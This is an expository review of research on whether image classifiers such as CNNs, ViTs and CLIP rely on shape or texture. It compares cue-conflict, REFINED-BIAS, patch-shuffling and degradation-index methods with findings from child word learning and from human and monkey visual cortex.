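| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent changes | 33.3 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
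| + longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

These changes produced a network that usually follows shape, without using any repainted pictures. Sketches have almost no texture, so they are a separate check on whether the network got better at recognising shape. Colour distortion alone accounted for most of the improvement on sketches, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The last three changes raised shape bias from 36.1% to 62.2%, but they raised sketch accuracy by less than one percentage point and lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost five.

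The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. Networks trained without the extra image changes still chose texture more often than shape, whatever their objective and architecture. But Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from the networks' later layers than the final labels reflected, so a network that labels an image by texture may also have detected its shape.

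### Shuffled test images and adversarial training

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* tested whether adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes that cause errors, makes a network depend more on shape. The study used repainted test images to remove texture and patch-shuffled ones to disrupt shape. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on intact images, the study included as a control an underfitted network, trained normally but only to about the same accuracy as the adversarially trained ones.

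The table shows results for the network trained against the strongest changes of one type. Scores on damaged images include only those the same network labelled correctly when intact.

| Dataset | Training | Intact | Shuffled, grid size 2 | Shuffled, grid size 4 | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 83.3 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| Caltech-256 | Underfitted | 69.0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 9.8 |
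| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 66.4 | 58.1 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.0 | 66.7 | 24.9 | 7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Underfitted | 60.1 | 59.2 | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 54.4 | 41.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 |

On both datasets, the adversarially trained network did worst on images shuffled at these grid sizes and best on repainted ones. General weakness can't easily explain both results, so they support the idea that this network depends more on shape.

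On Caltech-256 at a grid size of 4, the adversarially trained network scored 31 points below the ordinary network, but the underfitted control also scored 18 points below the ordinary network. Lower overall accuracy could therefore explain more than half of the gap. The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is clearer because the underfitted network did almost as well on shuffled images as the ordinary one.

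Another experiment suggests a broader explanation, that adversarially trained networks rely on coarse detail. On Caltech-256 images filtered to keep only coarse detail, an adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the ordinary one 15.8%. With only fine detail left, the adversarially trained network scored 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. Coarse detail includes an object's overall shape, but also large areas of colour and shading, so relying on coarse detail is not quite the same as relying on shape.

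### Problems with cue-conflict images

Kim and colleagues found that many cue-conflict images do not show both cues clearly. In some, the texture almost erases the shape, as when a bear covered in clock faces no longer looks like a bear. In others, the texture also contains pieces of shape. They asked 22 people to name both classes in each image. People recognised 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

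Such an imbalance can make people seem to prefer shape when they merely fail to recognise the texture. To see how much difference this could make, imagine people with no preference at all. They recognise the shape in 78% of images and, independently, the texture in 42%. They name whichever one they recognise, and pick at random if they recognise both. Their shape bias would be

$$\frac{0.78 \times 0.58 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.78 \times 0.42}{1 - 0.22 \times 0.58} \approx 0.71.$$

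The appropriate baseline is closer to 71% than to 50%. The measured 95.9% is still much higher, so people probably prefer shape in these images.

Burgert and colleagues point to two other features of the test that may exaggerate the difference between people and CNNs. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. This favours texture in CNNs, which combine evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking on icons showing each object's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

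### Why a ratio can mislead

Kim and colleagues also object to the shape bias formula. A network that labels 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture, even though the second network recognises both cues ten times as often. The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

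In one experiment, researchers compressed several ResNets by storing the numbers inside them with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision decreased, accuracy on ordinary images fell, but the cue-conflict score indicated a growing preference for shape.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue separately. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and iPod, appear as white contours on black. Ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and cheetah, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of these shapes and 87% of the textures. The score for shape is

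$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label when the network ranks all its possible labels for image $i$. A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 0.5 and a correct hundredth guess as 0.01. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
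|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, one modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, repainted and ordinary pictures | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |

The BagNet is a useful check on the method because its windows are too small to contain most shapes. It scores close to zero on shape and high on texture. The modern training recipe made ResNet-50 much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at recognising textures, but its cue-conflict score hardly changed, so the ratio does not capture these gains.

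The two tests disagree most about adversarial training. It raised the cue-conflict score from 22% to 74%, but in the other test it lowered sensitivity to both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues treat this as a fault of the cue-conflict test, since they expected adversarial training to have no effect on the preference for shape or texture. The results on shuffled and repainted images above cast doubt on that expectation. The new images may also be a problem, because thin white contours consist mostly of fine detail, which adversarially trained networks handle badly. Such a network might miss a shape in a contour drawing but still recognise it in a photograph.

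REFINED-BIAS also uses different classes for shape and texture, and a different choice of classes could change either score. The ordinary ResNet-50's almost equal scores therefore do not prove that it uses both cues equally. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, the expected effects of training designed to favour shape were no longer statistically significant. Comparing networks on the same images is more reliable than comparing a single network's two scores.

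The choice of test also affects whether a preference for shape appears to correlate with higher accuracy. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50s trained in different ways were more accurate on ImageNet if they preferred texture, but among networks with different architectures, the more accurate ones preferred shape. In REFINED-BIAS, a stronger preference for shape correlated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. For the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to each cue, so recognising both shape and texture well may matter more than preferring one of them.

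### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from photographs instead of using images with conflicting cues. They compared 20 people with 12 networks on 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 classes. They chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence.

Each person saw each photograph once, intact, shuffled at a grid size of 3 or 6, smoothed with a bilateral filter to reduce texture, or converted to grayscale. The timing followed that of the cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose from written class names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on intact images.

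| Observer | Grid size 3 | Grid size 6 | Texture smoothed | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
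| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |

Shuffling images at a grid size of 6 reduced accuracy the most, both for people and for every network. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy after this shuffling, but 80% when the filter removed texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs of this kind depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. In a further test, pretrained networks were more accurate when only shape remained than when only texture did.

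This result contradicts the cue-conflict test less directly than it seems to. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture conflict, while the removal test measures whether the network can still classify an image without one of them. For example, a network might be able to recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur, but give slightly more weight to fur. It would classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant every time, for a shape bias of zero. But it would still recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph after the fur was smoothed away, because the outline is enough.

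### How much depends on training and scoring

The ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy at a grid size of 6 with modern training, compared with 28% with basic training. Burgert and colleagues attribute the difference to better training, which may teach a network to use a wider range of features. But familiarity with broken-up images could also explain it. Modern training often includes CutMix, which greatly raised accuracy on shuffled images in Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's experiments without changing shape bias.

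The paper's list of training settings fits this explanation. It includes CutMix for all eight networks that kept more than 43% of their accuracy at a grid size of 6, and for none of the other four. This is only a correlation, since the networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to assemble the list from several sources. Training otherwise identical networks with and without CutMix would be a better test.

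The scoring also affects the comparison with people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right class had a probability above 50%. Burgert and colleagues rescored three CNNs by their most probable class, whatever its probability. At a grid size of 6, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 36.1% for the ResNet-50 with basic training, and from 64.7% to 74.8% for ConvNeXtV2.

With this scoring, ConvNeXtV2 was within 2.3 points of people on every kind of damage, while CLIP was within 3.0 points under the original scoring. The researchers suggest that learning from captions makes CLIP more like people, but a CNN trained without captions can come about as close if the scoring rule changes. It isn't obvious which rule is fairer, because people didn't have to be more than 50% sure but could decline to answer.

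### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang and colleagues argue that the drops in accuracy caused by shuffling and smoothing are not directly comparable, because the two operations can differ in strength. They propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which measures how much harder the classes become to separate after each kind of damage.

They calculate it without using any of the networks under test:

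1. Divide each image into regions at three scales and use wavelets to describe the patterns in each region. Wavelets are small waves that capture detail of a given size at a given place.
2. Use the intact images to find up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 classes.
3. Calculate the same combinations for the damaged images, and compare how well the classes separate before and after.

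Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the resulting list of numbers for image $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ the average for class $k$, $n_k$ the number of images in that class and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average over all images. Separability is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them,

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

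where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index is then

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If $J$ is 4 for intact images and 1 for blurred ones, the SDI is 0.75. Another distortion that reduces $J$ to 1 counts as equally damaging.

Jiang and colleagues blurred and distorted the images by varying amounts and compared five CNNs at similar values of SDI. All five lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, and they attribute the opposite result in earlier work to unequal damage to the images.

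### Did the matching change the result?

Jiang and colleagues also replaced both transformations, using grid distortion instead of patch-shuffling and Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. The table shows how much the choice of transformation matters. It gives the percentage of accuracy that each CNN kept at one fixed strength of each transformation, before any matching.

| CNN | Blur | Distortion |
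|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Average | 68.3 | 72.3 |

Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur even before matching by SDI. Matching reversed the order only for EfficientNet, so it cannot be the main reason the two studies disagree. The new transformations are a more likely explanation.

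ConvNeXt appears in both studies. With the original transformations, it kept 91% of its accuracy when texture was the target and 61% when shape was. With the new transformations, it kept 64% for texture and 75% for shape. The versions of the network and the scoring may differ between the studies, but the changes are large and go in opposite directions.

Gaussian blur removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter. On the scores Burgert and colleagues use, blur lowers texture to 0.349 and shape to 0.662, while the bilateral filter lowers them to 0.521 and 0.796. CNNs may therefore lose some of their accuracy under blur because it damages shape.

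The SDI's measurements depend on where each pattern lies in the image, so moving the parts of an object could raise the SDI even if the object remains easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues criticised earlier shape scores for the same fault. Grid distortion moves almost everything in the image, so the SDI may overstate the damage it does. If so, a distortion would be milder than a blur with the same SDI, which would make CNNs seem to rely on texture.

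The calculation may also overfit the intact images. It uses up to 512 measurements per image to separate only 800 images, then measures how well the classes separate on those same images. With so many measurements, some of the apparent separation will be accidental, and almost any change to the images could reduce it. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but if they also use the wavelet measurements, their agreement does not rule out a fault in those measurements.

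Researchers could also match the damage from blurring and distortion by training new networks on each type of image and choosing strengths of each at which the networks reach the same accuracy. This match might hold only for the kind of network they trained.

The evidence does not settle whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture. The answer changes with the transformation, and nobody has shown that a given blur removes as much texture as a given distortion removes shape. Comparing networks under the same transformation avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues found that five ViTs kept 84% of their accuracy on average under both blur and distortion, well above the CNNs' averages.

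### Newer networks and vision-language models

ViTs also preferred texture in the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues tested six ViTs and related networks trained on ImageNet, and 66–79% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched texture. In REFINED-BIAS, however, all six were more sensitive to shape than to texture.

The same study tested six networks trained on much larger collections. Three were versions of OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and three were versions of DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels. In REFINED-BIAS, all six showed a statistically significant preference for shape. In the cue-conflict test, all three DINOv2 networks did, but only one OpenCLIP network did. Greater sensitivity to either cue was again associated with higher ImageNet accuracy.

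These results suggest that newer networks recognise shape better than the CNNs of 2018 did. The most recent network in the comparisons by Burgert and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues is MobileNetV4, from 2024, so the results do not cover the large vision-language models of 2026.

Measured shape bias can easily shift even when the model does not change. In an experiment with an earlier vision-language model in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, noise raised the model's shape bias and patch-shuffling lowered it.

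Noise and shuffling can therefore steer a model towards one cue by damaging the other. The ratio alone does not show, for example, whether a model given noisy images recognised more shapes or only fewer textures. Researchers would also need to report how many images the model labelled correctly by each cue.

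## Shape, texture and colour in human vision

People recognise objects mainly by shape, but psychologists have found that this reliance develops with experience and varies with the task. Neuroscientists have found that much of the visual brain nonetheless responds to objects in a texture-like way. Even so, researchers who compare classifiers with people often treat human vision as a fixed standard that relies on shape.

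### How children extend a new word

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested which features of an object children attend to when they learn its name. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. A researcher showed a three-year-old a blue wooden toy, about two inches square and shaped like a U, and gave it a made-up name: "This is a dax." The researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the first toy in size and texture but had a different shape. The researcher held up each toy and asked "Is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax.

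Asking a child to choose between a U made of sponge and a wooden toy of another shape is much like showing a classifier a cue-conflict image, because the child can match the shape or the material but not both. However, the child has just learned the word from one object, while a classifier trained on ImageNet has seen about a thousand labelled pictures of each class.

Two- and three-year-olds and adults applied an object's name to other objects of the same shape even when the texture or size differed, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed the thirty years of research that followed in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the original experiment had too few children and too little statistical power by today's standards, but conclude from later studies that the effect is robust.

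The test measures whether children know that shape, and not colour, size or texture, is likely to determine which objects share a name. It does not measure how well they see shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the toys have very simple shapes, that the correct toy matches the first one's shape exactly, and that the others have no parts in common with it. Almost any child can see which toy matches. The cue-conflict test, by contrast, also depends on whether a network can detect the shape.

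### Is the bias about words or about objects?

Children might attend to shape because they have learned that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Or they might believe more generally that shape shows what kind of thing an object is, in which case they should also attend to shape when nobody mentions a name.

Studies disagree on whether children match objects by shape when they hear no name. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* summarises earlier studies in which participants saw an object and were asked only to find one that matched. Adults still chose by shape, but children did not. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, however, three-year-olds chose by shape both when they extended a new name and when they had to pick an object of the same kind.

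The wording may explain the disagreement. An instruction to find a match doesn't specify which property has to match, so a child can reasonably choose by colour or size. A question about kinds, like a question about names, calls for a category as the answer. If this explanation is right, the bias depends on being asked about categories, whether or not the question involves a word to be learned or applied. A classifier can only choose a class, so its task is closer to the naming test than to the matching test.

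### How experience shapes the bias

Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child can say predicts the shape bias better than age does. Individual children develop a strong shape bias at about the time they start to learn nouns faster. This timing alone does not show whether the bias helps word learning or results from it. But in several experiments, researchers taught young children to attend to shape earlier than usual, and the children then learned nouns faster outside the laboratory. Late talkers, children with specific language impairment and autistic children do not show the same bias as children whose vocabulary develops typically.

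Children also learn when shape is the wrong cue. English speakers say "a cup" but "some sand". Objects that share a count noun, such as "cup", "table" or "chair", usually have the same shape, while substances that share a mass noun, such as "oatmeal", "sand" or "milk", are the same material. If a researcher calls something "a dax", children extend the word to things of the same shape. If the researcher calls a non-solid substance "some dax", English-speaking children attend more to its material. They don't make this shift when "some dax" refers to a solid object, so they combine the grammar with what they see.

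English-speaking two-year-olds extend an object's name to others of the same shape, even if the object has eyes or shoes that suggest an animal. By the age of three, they require such objects to match in several properties, including texture. Japanese-speaking children already use both shape and texture for animal-like objects at two. Japanese has separate verbs for animate and inanimate things, but it lacks the pervasive English distinction between nouns that take "a" and nouns that take "some".

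In one comparison, children heard names for objects with four short pieces of pipe cleaner that could pass for limbs. Japanese-speaking children, who also heard the verb for living things, extended a name only to objects with the same shape and texture. English-speaking children extended it by shape, as if the objects were artefacts. Kucker and colleagues conclude that children pick up statistical regularities in the language and objects around them, which direct their attention when they hear a new word.

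On this account, children's shape bias comes partly from their "training data", much as training on repainted pictures gave a CNN a shape bias of 81%. But many of a young child's nouns name household objects with a typical shape, while ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and fur is very useful for telling them apart. Some of the difference between children and networks may therefore come from the categories they had to learn rather than how they process images.

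Learning some names is evidently not enough to produce a shape bias. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* reports giving the dax test to Gable, a dog that fetched toys by name. Size mattered to Gable, according to a headline in Scientific American. A single dog is weak evidence about dogs in general, but the result shows that the test can detect preferences for features other than shape.

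### Parts before whole shapes

Very young children often recognise objects by a characteristic part, such as a duck's bill, a cat's whiskers or a car's wheels. They learn to abstract the three-dimensional shape of a whole object later, and according to Kucker and colleagues the shape bias depends on this ability. In the terms used for classifiers, bills and wheels are local shape, like the flamingo's beak that BagNets recognised.

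Adults still have the earlier route, and can recognise a dog from a silhouette, a cartoon or a paw sticking out from under a blanket. They also know much more about familiar objects than their typical shape, and both children and adults rely on shape more for a new category than for a well-known one. Kucker and colleagues therefore describe the shape bias as a first guess about what a new name means. A classifier, by contrast, is tested on shape only with classes it already knows, for which people also have other cues.

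### Scrambled objects in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. Researchers find the parts of the brain that respond to objects by comparing the response to intact pictures with that to scrambled ones. Grid scrambling, the common control condition, is the same operation as patch-shuffling.

The comparison works because visual areas respond to different features. The primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, contains neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, each within a small part of the visual field. Shuffling preserves most short lines and adds new ones at the seams, so these neurons have at least as much to respond to. The lateral occipital cortex (LO), further along the visual pathway, responds most strongly to pictures of objects. If LO responds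 less after the pieces are shuffled, researchers usually interpret this to mean that it depends on the object's shape.

That interpretation has the same weakness as the shuffling test for classifiers, because moving the pieces changes more than shape. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* used a statistical model of texture to measure how scrambling an object on a grid changes a picture's features. The study found that LO responds more strongly to smooth surfaces than to textured ones, whether or not the picture shows an object. It even responded more strongly to faces without freckles than to the same faces with freckles. Shuffling an object makes it look rougher by adding seams across its surfaces, and this roughness could explain part of the lower response.

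As a control in their tests of classifiers, Burgert and colleagues laid the seams over an intact photograph. The same control would be useful in a scanner. If seams alone lowered the response in LO by almost as much as the full shuffle did, a weaker response to scrambled pictures would be poor evidence that the region responds to shape.

### Scrambling an object while keeping its texture statistics

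Texture synthesis avoids seams altogether. It describes a picture by statistics that do not depend on where anything is, and then generates a new picture with the same statistics. One common method uses the features inside a CNN. Let $F_j(p)$ be the strength of feature $j$ at position $p$, out of $N$ positions. For every pair of features, the program computes

$$G_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} F_j(p)\,F_k(p),$$

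which is large when the two features tend to occur in the same places. It then adjusts an image of random noise until its values of $G$ match those of the original.

The sum runs over all positions, so their order makes no difference. Suppose an image has four positions, with a stripe at the first and third and an orange patch at the first and fourth. The two features coincide at one position out of four, so $G = 1/4$. Rearranging the positions doesn't change this value, as long as features at the same position move together. An image synthesised to match the values of $G$ for a tiger photo may therefore be full of orange and black stripes but contain no tiger.

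Such statistics do not always let people recognise objects. In one experiment in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, participants performed at chance when identifying synthetic pictures that matched the original objects in every feature the model measured. In another, untrained participants classified the appearance of objects well above chance if the objects differed enough in those features. The statistics thus carried some visible information, but not enough to identify an object. The paper concludes that human vision uses more features than the model describes.

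*Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* generated pictures of varying complexity from the statistics of different layers of a deep network. Participants chose between two categories, which were either broad or fine. For some categories, they did better than chance even with the simplest pictures. Accuracy on those pictures was higher for broad categories than fine ones, and for natural objects than artificial ones.

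These results are compatible. People may be able to tell from fur that a picture shows an animal, but not which animal, and choosing between two broad categories is much easier than identifying an object. The deep network's features may also capture small shapes that the older texture model misses. If so, the simplest pictures should be the most similar in the two studies, and running the same task on both sets of pictures would be informative.

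### Texture-like responses in object areas

A stronger test is whether brain areas associated with objects respond differently to an object and to a synthetic version with the same texture. If people can easily tell the two apart but an area's responses to them are indistinguishable, the area does not contain the object's shape in a form that directly explains what people see.

In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) argues that the human visual cortex encodes information about objects, but not in a form that directly supports perceiving them. In this view, the cortex provides a large collection of complex, texture-like features that other processes can combine in different ways, rather than a fixed set of detectors for familiar objects.

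In monkeys, researchers can measure single neurons. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* tested whether brains and networks encode different information, given that people rely on shape and networks rely on texture. The study varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects. It found a texture bias in the monkeys' cortex too.

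Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded how strongly a neuron responded to images from a generative network. A program then used these responses to produce new images that should excite the neuron more. The researchers ran this loop with two kinds of generator, one emphasising texture and the other the structure of objects.

If a neuron detected whole objects, the object generator should have found much better images for it. Neurons in V1 and V4, an area midway along the pathway, matched the texture generator more closely. Further along, in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, many neurons responded equally well to the best images from both generators. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to local motifs found in both kinds of image rather than to whole objects.

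A local motif is not necessarily texture in the everyday sense. For example, a dark spot with a pale rim could be part of an animal's eye or of a pattern on a leaf. The results are therefore clearer evidence of a preference for local structure than of a preference for repeating surface patterns.

### How people can still recognise objects by shape

Behaviour can be guided by shape even if no single neuron responds to a complete shape. Suppose one group of neurons responds to feathers on the left of the picture, another to a beak-like motif on the right, and a third to a thin leg below. No group detects a bird, but each covers only part of the visual field, so their combined activity shows where the parts are, and a later stage could recognise the bird from that arrangement. Such a population can preserve the arrangement, which the formula for $G$ discards by averaging over the whole image.

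In his dissertation, Jagadeesh presents evidence that attention is necessary in this later stage to turn the texture-like features into a form that better supports object perception. He also finds that people must be able to draw on different visual areas depending on the task. Judging the grain of wood and recognising a chair made from it would then start from many of the same responses but use them differently.

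Hermann and colleagues found more information about shape in the later layers of CNNs than the networks' labels reflected. A network's features and its labels can therefore lead to different conclusions about which cue it uses, just as brain responses and behaviour can in people. A network that labels images by texture differs from people in its answers, but its features may still resemble those of the visual cortex.

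The attention explanation does not settle how much of the processing happens outside the visual cortex. Attention could strengthen the useful responses within the visual areas or change how later areas use them. The visual cortex may also contain more information about arrangement than researchers can detect. An fMRI measurement combines the activity of very many neurons, so two arrangements that excite different neurons within the same small region could produce almost identical measurements. The recordings from single neurons reduce this concern, but they come from monkeys and from a limited number of cells.

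### Colour when shape is missing

Colour has little influence on how children extend new names, and adults lost almost no accuracy on grey photographs in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues. This doesn't show that people hardly use colour, because the photographs were easy and shape was available in all of them. With accuracy near its maximum, only response times or ratings could show whether recognition was slower or less confident.

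In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, however, people categorised the simplest texture images, which lack the object's shape, better in colour than in grey. An orange surface with black stripes suggests a tiger more strongly than a grey one with the same stripes. The advantage for natural objects in this study may have a related cause, since leaves and fur vary less in colour and texture than manufactured objects, which come in many materials and almost any colour.

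To measure how much colour contributes to recognition, researchers would have to show every object in four versions: whole in colour, whole in grey, texture only in colour, and texture only in grey. If removing colour lowers accuracy only for the texture versions, people rely on colour when they can't use shape. If it also slows responses to whole objects, they use colour even when shape would be enough. The same design would work for classifiers.

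### Predicting brain responses from damaged images

Jiang and colleagues combined the two lines of research by testing whether damage to shape or texture makes a network's features less useful for predicting brain activity. They used the same five CNNs and five ViTs as in their classification tests, along with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people viewing thousands of photographs.

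For each participant and each small location on the surface of the cortex, they fitted a linear model on intact photographs to predict the response from a network's features. They then kept the model fixed and gave the network new photographs, first intact and then damaged by Gaussian blur or grid distortion. They compared both predictions with the participant's response to the intact photograph.

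If $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured responses across the test images, the score at one location is

$$\frac{\max(0, r)^2}{c},$$

where $c$ is the noise ceiling. Responses to the same picture vary from one viewing to the next, and $c$ is the share of the variation that a perfect model could explain. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If blur lowers $r$ to 0.4, the score drops to 0.32, a loss of 0.18.

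Both kinds of damage lowered the scores of CNNs and ViTs, but the ViTs' scores fell less. Under grid distortion, this held across the visual regions the study outlined. The ViTs' advantage in classification therefore extends to the features that predict brain activity.

The experiment measures how far blurring or distorting a picture moves a network's features away from those that predicted the brain's response to the intact picture. The participants saw only intact pictures, so the experiment does not show how the brain responds to altered ones. A network with stable features will do well even if people's brain responses to the altered pictures would change a great deal. To test whether ViTs react to these alterations as people do, researchers would need recordings of people looking at the altered pictures.

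The study also measures the loss by subtraction, which favours networks with lower initial scores. A CNN that falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and a ViT that falls from 0.40 to 0.24 both lose 40% of their score, but subtraction gives a loss of 0.20 for the CNN and 0.16 for the ViT. Relative losses would show whether this affects the comparison.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks differ in their training too, and one of the ViTs comes from CLIP. In the classification test, ViTs varied widely under the same blur. DeiT3 kept 93.5% of its accuracy, while a ViT trained on ImageNet kept 73.1%, less than one of the CNNs did. An average over five networks can hide such differences. Comparing pairs of CNNs and ViTs with the same training would show the effect of architecture more clearly.

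### Which comparisons between people and machines are fair

Funke, whose doctoral dissertation includes three case studies of human and machine vision, found that comparing the two is not always straightforward and proposed a checklist to make the conclusions more reliable. The experiments on shape and texture show why any such checklist should cover viewing time, response method and experience.

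Burgert and colleagues showed participants a square for 300 milliseconds, then the photograph for 200, then a noise pattern for 200. The noise limits feedback, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Most image classifiers process a picture in a single pass without such feedback, so the short exposure makes the comparison between people and classifiers fairer.

A short exposure may also remove part of what makes human vision work, since it leaves less time for attention to reorganise texture-like responses, if people need that step to perceive an object. People still strongly favoured shape in the cue-conflict test, where the exposure was equally short, so they do not need a long look to use shape. A short exposure suits questions about how people and networks process a picture at first sight, but a test of whether a classifier can replace a radiologist should give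 the radiologist as much time as the job allows.

The response method can affect which cue people use, as the outline icons in the cue-conflict test may have done. The number of options also affects what a score means. A score of 70% is 40% of the way from chance to perfect with two options, but 68% of the way with sixteen. Results from a two-category test therefore cannot be compared directly with those from a 16-class test, and people and networks should choose from the same list of categories.

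Unlike networks, people also get tired or distracted. Burgert and colleagues added an attention check every 100 trials and excluded the trials that participants failed. Without such checks, lapses in attention could be mistaken for difficulty with damaged images.

Experience is harder to match between people and networks. Adults have spent years seeing objects from many angles, but most have never practised on shuffled photographs, while some networks were trained on images cut up in similar ways. Comparing untrained people with these networks makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the use of shape or from practice. Researchers can give both people and networks practice on the damaged images, or give it to neither. Studies of children would also need to account for vocabulary, because two children of the same age can differ in shape bias if one knows more words.
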